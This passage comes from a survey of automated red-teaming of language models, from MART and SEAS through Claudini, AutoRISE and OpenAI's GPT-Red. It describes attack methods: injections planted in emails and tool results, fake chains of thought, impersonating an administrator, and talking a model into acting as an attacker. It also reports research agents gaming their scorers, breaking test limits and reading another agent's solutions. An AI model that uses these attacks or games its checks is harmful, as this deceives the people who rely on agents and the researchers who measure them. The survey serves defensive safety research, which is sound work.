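Prompt injection avoided this problem because the goal's test was the only measure of success. The attackers trained on injections in web pages and were then tested on 1,102 new goals, with the injections placed in the results of software tools. The prompted attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Success rose to 32% with a reward for each goal, 42% with several attempts, and 35% with the reward for style. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20.

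Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge instead of the target, which they call an open problem. Their method made this problem more serious, because a model now wrote the success criteria as well as applying them.

### Training attacker and defender in turn

In the work described so far, the target model stayed fixed. When a developer repairs a model, its weak points change, so an attacker that learned to beat the old version may be out of date. *MART* and *SEAS* addressed this by training the attacker and the target in alternating rounds. Self-play training is a related but faster method, in which the attacker and defender train at the same time and each earns rewards for beating the other. OpenAI used it at production scale in 2026.

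In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with about 2,400 prompts written by people at Meta and kept 700 of them for testing. The attacker and the target both began as versions of LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. The attacker first learned to turn one harmful prompt into another of the same kind. In each round it wrote variations on its previous successes, the target answered, and two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's next training set. Answers went into the target's training set only if they were both safe and helpful, so the target could not do well by refusing everything.

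After four rounds, the target committed violations up to 84.7% less often on adversarial test prompts and followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, ran three rounds with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and about 16,000 starting prompts, many of them from crowdworkers. Each round produced 125,000 combinations of prompt and reply for Llama Guard 2 to judge. *MART* had trained only on good examples, but *SEAS* used pairs, through a method called direct preference optimization. For the attacker, each pair held a prompt p₁ that had worked and a prompt p₀ that had failed, both written from the same starting examples. Training increases

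log(π(p₁)/π₀(p₁)) − log(π(p₀)/π₀(p₀))

where π is the attacker in training and π₀ is its version from the previous round. The expression starts at 0 and reaches about 1.4 when the attacker has become twice as likely to write the successful prompt and half as likely to write the failed one. The target trained in the same way on a safe and an unsafe reply to one prompt. Pairs made a large difference. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the first round's data left the target's rate of unsafe replies slightly higher than before, at 67.9% compared with 62.2%, while one pass with pairs brought it down to 21.4%.

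Diao and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The figures are the share of replies that the judge marked unsafe.

| | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
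| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker almost never succeeded against the final target, but the final attacker succeeded 74% of the time, more often than the original attacker had at the start. On a fixed set of test prompts, the target's rate of unsafe replies fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, lower than GPT-4's 15.5%. A developer who looked only at the fixed test would greatly overestimate the model's safety against an attacker that had adapted to it.

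When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the target ended up ahead instead. The newest attacker's success rate against the newest target fell from 32.9% to 1.1% after three rounds. They treat this as confirmation that the method carries over to other models, which is fair with respect to the target's safety. But it also means that alternating training can end with either side ahead, and the reason isn't clear from the experiments.

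The attacker's skill carried over to models it had not trained against. Its success rate against Llama3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, rose from 6.02% to 56.68%. This is an increase of 50.66 percentage points (the paper calls it 50.66%), to more than nine times the original rate. Most of the increase came in the third round. Against GPT-4, the rate rose from 16% to 66%.

### What the companies did, and what they left to people

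Leading developers were using similar methods by 2024. In June, Anthropic published an overview of its red-teaming, which Lazzaro (2024) summarized for Fortune in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*. One model, the red team, generates attacks likely to produce a particular unwanted behavior. For the blue team's part, Anthropic then fine-tunes a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks. According to the overview, this allows quick iteration and makes it easier to test for many risks. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's hope that repeating the process would "devise new attack vectors", which would have given models some of the work of inventing attacks. But Anthropic also described automated red-teaming as something to "complement manual testing".

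Much of Anthropic's testing still depended on people. Specialists looked for national security risks, serious abuse and problems specific to a region or language. Others tested images and other media, and members of the public took part in open-ended events. According to the overview, specialists find subtle problems that others would miss, but their work is hard to scale and often turns up isolated failures that reveal little about ordinary use.

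Specialists were especially important where a wrong answer can look right, as with the weapon instructions that some crowdworkers had asked for in 2022. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak the model and assessed what it knew. Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into repeatable automated tests. For elections, Anthropic (2024) similarly combined in-depth testing by experts with large automated evaluations.

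In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024), OpenAI wrote that more capable models can help think up goals, judge whether attacks succeed and measure how much attacks differ, as in the method from Beutel and colleagues. The company used manual, automated and mixed testing, and expected stronger models to find mistakes on a larger scale.

People decided what to test. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities by considering what a new model might be able to do, what had gone wrong with earlier models and how customers might use the new one. Outside testers could then refine or widen those priorities. For the o1 models, outside testing covered jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, natural science and AI research. In the OpenAI white paper describing this process, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that the purposes of red-teaming include finding new risks, looking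 for gaps in safeguards and building public trust in the results.

After a campaign, people at OpenAI also had to decide whether each troubling example broke an existing rule or showed the need for a new one. A model that applies written criteria can't decide this, because the relevant criterion may not have been written yet. OpenAI expected this work to become harder, since people will need more expertise to judge the answers of more capable models.

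## 2025 to mid-2026: stronger models make stronger attackers

Much of the skill of attacker models in 2023 and 2024 came from people, who either described known techniques in the attacker's instructions or designed a reward for training it. As general-purpose models improved, researchers began to ask how much of this help an attacker still needed. By spring 2026, researchers were also using models to invent attack methods, a task GOAT's developers had left to human testers.

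### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, which gives it room to plan. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested how well such models attack other models. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the nine targets included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each attacker received about a page of instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked with the target for ten turns without supervision. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. Only a score of 5, for detailed help that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

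The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as broken if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target. That allows 36 conversations and 360 replies per request, so the rate is a poor measure of any particular pairing. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 broke 90% of the requests on at least one target, Grok 3 Mini 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and Qwen3 only 13%. The targets differed even more. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, 34% against o4-mini and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The conversations clearly mattered, because no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of the requests when the researchers made them directly.

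Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, although its instructions forbade this. At other times it stopped acting as the attacker and argued for caution. All four attackers were strong models for their time, so general ability alone probably doesn't explain the spread from 13% to 90%.

The instructions also named eight persuasion strategies, asked for a plan over several turns and explained how to respond to a refusal. The attackers mostly used the listed strategies, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw "little additional creativity". People had therefore supplied the techniques, much as they had for GOAT, and the models planned and carried out the conversations.

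It is also unclear how much reasoning helped, since all four attackers were reasoning models. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes a more direct test. Asking an attacker to think first did not improve its attacks when it was only prompted, but it did after the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on examples.

### Success and the gap in ability

Four attackers are too few to show whether attack skill rises with general ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were open models of many sizes from five families, and the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, the researchers tried known attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests and recorded the success rate of the best method. Attackers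 had up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to psychology.

An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. The rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. More capable targets were also harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

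Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve. If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions, the gap in ability is

δ = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t))

and for a typical target, the success rate s follows

log(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

The gap is zero when the two scores are equal, positive when the attacker scores higher, and negative when the target does. For an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the best one in the study, the formula gives a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target with the same score, and 5% against a target that scores 85%.

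A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also matched the results for the newest closed models fairly well. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggested, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. General ability is therefore only a rough guide to a target's defenses, and a developer can make a model harder to break than its ability predicts.

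Scores in the social sciences, which the researchers define to include psychology, health and philosophy, best predicted an attacker's success. Science and engineering scores predicted it less well. This makes sense if jailbreaking by conversation is largely persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. Strong models do well in nearly every subject, so all the correlations were high, and a multiple-choice exam does not test whether a model can persuade anyone.

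The judge mattered much less than the attacker. When the researchers paired two fixed attackers with judges of different ability, the share of requests broken within 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge helped only in picking out the best attempt.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how often human red-teamers would succeed. They assigned people an exam score of 89.8%. By the formula above, people would succeed 31% of the time against a model with the same score and 11% of the time against one that scored 95%. I put little weight on the exact figures, because an exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking models.

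 People also carry a trick that worked on one request over to the next, which the attackers in this study could not do.

### Skill and willingness

The researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, so the 600 pairs measure skill alone. A model with its safety training intact will often refuse to attack another model.

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, got around this in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025). A person first jailbroke a safety-trained model through conversation so that it would agree to act as an attacker. The model then planned attacks on other models, and sometimes on itself, and learned from its failed attempts. Scale AI reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the attacker, succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of a standard set of harmful requests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 91.0%.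 Human red-teamers reached 98%.

Scale AI reported that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly resisted the attacker's role, while the October version accepted it. The company first reported that GPT-4o could not do the work after similar prompting, but a later version of its paper lists GPT-4o among the models on which the method works.

These results suggest that safety training affects a model's willingness to attack more than its ability. A developer who wants to keep a model from doing adversarial work can't rely on never having taught it to attack. Refusals aren't much of a barrier either, if a conversation or a short round of fine-tuning can remove them.

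### What training adds

Training can still make an attacker much better than its general ability would suggest. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), since updated, reports that trained attackers with a billion parameters have jailbroken far larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not cover such cases, but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

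In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training the attacker during the attack, separately for each harmful request. With 120 attempts per request, its success rate averaged 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for an attacker that made repeated attempts without this extra training. General ability and attack training therefore both help, and developers later used both. OpenAI trained a dedicated attacker, while Anthropic's Anvil depends on the general-purpose model that runs it.

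### People against an automated search

In October 2025, people could still find attacks that a strong automated method missed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it chose or adapted an attack for each defense. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

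For prompt injections, the researchers compared an automated search with a public competition that drew more than 500 people and offered a first prize of $8,000. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the more promising attempts went into the next round. The search and the competitors had 29 scenarios in common, each with a particular task, target and defense.

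In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favors the people because many of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect that restarting it several times would have helped considerably.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which beat the other two people. The search was well behind the crowd, which as a group succeeded in every scenario. In most of the competition's challenges, fewer than one submission in ten worked, so a success rate per attempt would have understated what people could do as a group.

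The results also fit poorly with the forecast that human attackers will matter less as models improve. GPT-5 was among the targets, and at least one person broke each scenario that used it. A crowd can succeed through one member's unusual idea, which a measure of average ability doesn't capture.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because their automated attackers sometimes exploited the scoring. Against one defense, an attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defense. The researchers concluded that human red-teaming remained a valuable complement to automated methods.

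### Adaptive and fixed attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Even a fairly modest attacker can be useful if it adapts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker for these two targets was Qwen3-32B, an open model with its refusals removed. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The study first appeared in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

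| Method | Opus 4.8: success rate | Fable 5: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, a branching search | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| PAIR, repeated revision (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% |

The table's per-attempt rates exaggerate the advantage of adapting, because a whole TAP search counts as one attempt while each fixed disguise counts separately. Counting successes avoids this problem. On Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded on 667 requests, and the fixed disguises succeeded 80 times in about 47,000 attempts. Even if those 80 successes were all on different requests, TAP succeeded on more than eight times as many. On Fable 5, the totals were 393 and 17, so TAP succeeded on at least 23 times as many.

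Feedback from the target explains only part of this. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round, so much of the benefit probably came from tailoring the attack to each request. Fable 5's lower rate under TAP may partly reflect the many attacks it didn't answer. When it did answer, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time, almost the same as the 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

Nasr and colleagues had found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. With no added defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in a standard fixed set, but their adaptive search broke it 75% of the time.

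Newer models weren't always harder to break. TAP succeeded on 8.75% of the requests against Fable 5.1, and a single persuasive rewrite on 7.63%, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker for this round, which may explain some of the increase. Still, in the same round, Fable 5.1 was safer than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under TAP, which a stronger attacker can't explain.

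### Claudini: an agent that edits attack algorithms

In all these experiments, the attacker worked within a method that people had designed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a new automated method for testing AI safeguards. A month later, *Claudini* (2026) gave a model the job of improving the methods themselves.

The model was a coding agent, which writes programs, runs them and works from the results. It began with 33 published attack algorithms and their scores. All of them need access to the target's internal numbers, as GCG does, so they work only on models the attacker can run itself. In each round, the agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and added it to the collection. The researchers adapted this loop from one Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher,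 had published for improving a small language model.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the loop produced better algorithms than any in the original collection. One test used an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI and 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agent had not seen. The best published algorithm succeeded on 19, and the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 30 and 32. In another test, the agent developed algorithms on three unrelated models, and the best algorithm then broke a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection in all 50 test cases. The best earlier algorithm had an 82% success rate after automatic tuning.

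To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers removed the collection, leaving only GCG. The agents could still use the internet. The table shows their best results on a task where the attack must make the target produce a random piece of text. The score, called the loss, would be 0 if the target were certain to produce that text.

| Agent | Loss with all 33 methods | Loss with GCG only |
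|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The best published algorithm scored 3.78 in its original form and 1.70 after automatic tuning. With GCG alone, Opus 4.6 beat the original version but lost to the tuned one. Its result partly relied on another published method, which it found online. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and made little progress.

The full runs show the same dependence. Most of the gains came from combining parts of published methods and tuning the result, and the researchers saw no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again. But recombination helped far more than tuning alone, which had got no further than 1.70. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because the agents could test only complete attacks and not smaller ideas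 along the way. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that agents could have created the body of human research they extended.

People also had to watch for cheating. Late in one run, after running out of real improvements, Opus 4.6 began to break the test's length limit and search for lucky random settings. Its score improved in development but not on unseen requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop using the shortcut. In another run, it found that Claude was working on the same computers, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and went back to an earlier point.

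### AutoRISE: an agent that edits attack programs

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from Microsoft, applied a similar loop to attacks in ordinary language, which need no access to the target's internals. Claude Opus 4.6 edited a program that wrote the attacks, chose among techniques and decided which target to try. After each test, it received the results and kept the change only if the score had improved. Attack success made up 60% of the score, and the rest rewarded variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and targets.

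The researchers then selected 200 successful attacks and tried them on five models that the agent had not used in development. On average, 40.0% succeeded, compared with 23.0% for the best of eight earlier collections. Both figures come from fixed prompts, so they don't show how AutoRISE compares with a method such as TAP that adapts to each target. The gain also varied widely between models. The 200 prompts succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini but only 3% on GPT-5.2. A second set, which the agent developed against harder targets, reached 8.5% on GPT-5.2.

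A separate experiment tested how much the agent's freedom mattered. In 30 rounds against GPT-4.1, average success in the later rounds was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new techniques, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The best rounds with the last two arrangements were almost equal, at 83% and 85%. Each arrangement had only one run, against one target, so the advantage of rewriting the program over adding techniques is less certain than the advantage of either over changing only the settings.

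AutoRISE's inventions were also modest. The starting program contained nine techniques written by people, and three of them produced 90% of the successes in the first development run. Against the harder targets, the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and the agent added two others that produced 97% of the successes. Both closely resemble techniques in research from 2024 and 2025, and the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints about advanced models.

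The two development runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours, with no people labeling the results. Before the runs, the researchers had to rewrite the judge's scoring guide because it often counted an answer as harmful just for discussing the forbidden subject. On examples that people had already labeled, only about two-thirds of the successes the judge reported with the first guide were real. With the new guide, this rose to 91%.

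## July 2026: OpenAI trains a dedicated attacker, GPT-Red

The agents that rewrote attack algorithms and programs in early 2026 had no special training for the job. OpenAI instead trained a model to attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on July 15, describes the model, also called GPT-Red, which specializes in prompt injections and helped to train the company's GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. An indirect injection is placed in outside material, like the planted review in the bookshop. A direct injection comes from the user, who tries to override the developer's rules, for example by telling the assistant that the shop has lifted its ban on spoilers.

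### From a browser attacker to GPT-Red

OpenAI had trained attackers before GPT-Red. The ones that Beutel and colleagues built in 2024 planted fairly simple instructions. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a much more ambitious version. It targeted the agent in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. The agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf.

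OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker proposed an injection, a simulator ran the browser agent on it, and the attacker received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over them. In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

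OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning partly because a prompt injection attack can take dozens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker may get feedback on whether it worked only at the end. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

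Precursors of GPT-Red then helped to train each new production model. The July announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first of these models, while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the project, gives GPT-5.2.

### Self-play with one small model

In the alternating training of 2023 and 2024, each side learned from an opponent that did not change during a round. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained both sides at the same time in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model played attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both.

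Each exchange began with a plain request, which was harmful half the time. The attacker rewrote a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender answered, and a classifier judged whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender earned points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's score was the reverse of the defender's, plus a bonus if the rewrite kept a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless. Without the harmless requests, the defender could have won every exchange by refusing.

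Liu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender gives no harmful answers at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. The proof assumes that the judge gives 0 to a bare refusal, a negative score to a harmful answer and a positive score to a good one. If a prompt still drew harmful answers, the attacker would gain by using it more and the defender would gain by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof covers only harm that the judge can recognize, and real training stops well short of an equilibrium.

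The largest of their five models, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful answers to 74% of one set of disguised requests before training. The rate fell to 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. PAIR's success rate against the model fell from 22% to 11%. An attacker that planned over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Self-play also kept the attacks varied. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, it used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%.

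### What GPT-Red controls and what earns a reward

Wallace and colleagues built most of GPT-Red's scenarios from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used in training, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. For an indirect injection, GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unimportant files, for example by replacing a search result or editing a calendar entry or a banner ad. It could not change anything with special authority, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. For a direct injection, it wrote one message that had lower priority than the rules it was trying to override, such as an order never to reveal a PIN.

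One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing a simulated password or deleting a folder.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final attack.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
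5. The defender carries on with its task from the point where it meets the attack.
6. Both models learn from their rewards.

The practice attempts in step 3 matter a great deal. The earlier experiments with PAIR left it unclear whether revising an attack worked better than starting again. Wallace and colleagues tested this with a prompted attacker that had no attack training. With the same number of queries, it broke more test cases when it could revise than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. GPT-Red also had better feedback than most outsiders get. It sometimes saw the defender's complete record of work, and it often saw the probabilities behind the defender's choice of words.

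The validity checks keep GPT-Red from earning rewards by changing things a real outsider couldn't reach. For jailbreaks, they also reject a prompt that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The scoring still had gaps. In one direct scenario, the rules banned emojis and symbols, and an attacker model won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic judge counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

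The defender earns rewards both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has to summarize ten customer reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. It could obey the instruction, refuse to read any reviews, or write the summary and ignore the instruction. If only resistance counted, refusing would score as well as writing the summary, and training could easily settle on refusing. With both rewards, writing the summary and ignoring the instruction scores highest.

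The attacker gains nothing by merely spoiling the task. Filling a web page with gibberish might stop the defender from finishing, but it wouldn't steal a password. When GPT-Red replaces an image the defender needs, it has to preserve the facts the user asked about.

### Many defenders and a very large training run

With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, as the 2022 attacker had. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, they trained an early version against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

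The attacks also became more complex during training. Early ones were commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, the attacker discovered what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, text that imitates the defender's working notes so that the defender treats a planted conclusion as its own. OpenAI had not seen this technique before, although an outside research group found it independently at about the same time. The fake chain of thought is a more substantial invention than the recombined techniques of the coding agents in early 2026.

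OpenAI gave this adversarial work to its most capable model at the time, training GPT-Red from GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI gives several reasons for devoting so much computing power to an attacker. Human red-teaming can't supply enough varied attacks to train a model, and the company's latest models scored near the maximum on the usual tests. Wallace and colleagues add the familiar problem that training on a fixed collection of attacks leaves a model open to attackers who adapt. In a smaller experiment, they trained defenders against a prompted attacker, the same attacker with practice attempts, and an attacker that kept learning through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most resistant defender, and did so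 fastest. This supports training the attacker, but it is weaker evidence about how much computing power that training needs.

### Tests against people, a vending machine and a coding agent

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%.

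The gap is large, but not all of it comes from attack training. Wallace and colleagues also tested a prompted GPT-5.5, which did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could practice on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, so the target may have been familiar to it even though the scenarios were new.

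The 13% is probably how often a typical human attack worked, rather than the share of scenarios that a crowd would eventually break. That share was 100% in the competition that Nasr and colleagues studied.

Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

The second test targeted a real agent, Vendy, which was built by the company Andon Labs and runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practice on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent with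 a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

The third test compared GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks. The target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Like human testers, each attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it learned to later tasks. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks and used less text. Training a model to attack therefore seems to help most on harder tasks, though ten tasks against one agent are a small sample.

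### How well GPT-5.6 resists

On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fake chains of thought had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and now succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also checked for needless refusals and lost abilities, and found no sign that either explained the model's improved safety.

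In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole types of task from training, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6.

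GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the judge had scored wrongly. This result is reassuring about known attacks, but the competitors had written them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI built the target, trained the attacker and ran the tests, and GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's attacks. A low success rate for GPT-Red may therefore partly reflect GPT-5.6's familiarity with its attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly says that only independent testing can show how well the results carry over to other applications.

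Some outside figures come from Anthropic, which Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes. They suggest a smaller improvement. On a benchmark of indirect injections, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The two companies' tests even rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests: success per attempt | Anthropic's figures: success within 15 attempts |
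|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its own Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 2.0%. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red, so the comparison excludes any gains from that training. Still, the reversed order is a good reason not to treat either company's rates as a general measure of safety.

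The improvement also did not clearly extend to jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had trained on less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in ChatGPT that August, Sol and Luna resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. That test excluded the safeguard classifiers OpenAI uses in its products.

### What a 0.05% failure rate means over many attempts

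A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. At the 3.77% rate for indirect injections, about 18 attempts would give an even chance of success, and 100 would give a 98% chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* raises the same concern about the indirect rate.

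Real attempts are not independent, so these figures can be wrong in either direction. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the others, the average success rate would still be 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would be no more likely to succeed than one. The figures Schneier quotes show some of this clustering. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 15 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured 20.0%.

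An attacker who learns from each failure, however, raises the risk, because later attempts are better. Once an injection works, the attacker can also plant it wherever other people's agents running on the same model are likely to read it.

TechRepublic notes that the percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Most real attackers are probably weaker than GPT-Red, and OpenAI's competition-style test left out the protections around the model, which raises the measured rate. The probability of a breach also depends heavily on what an agent has permission to do. For example, an injection can't make an agent send money if it lacks permission to.

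### Keeping the attacker apart

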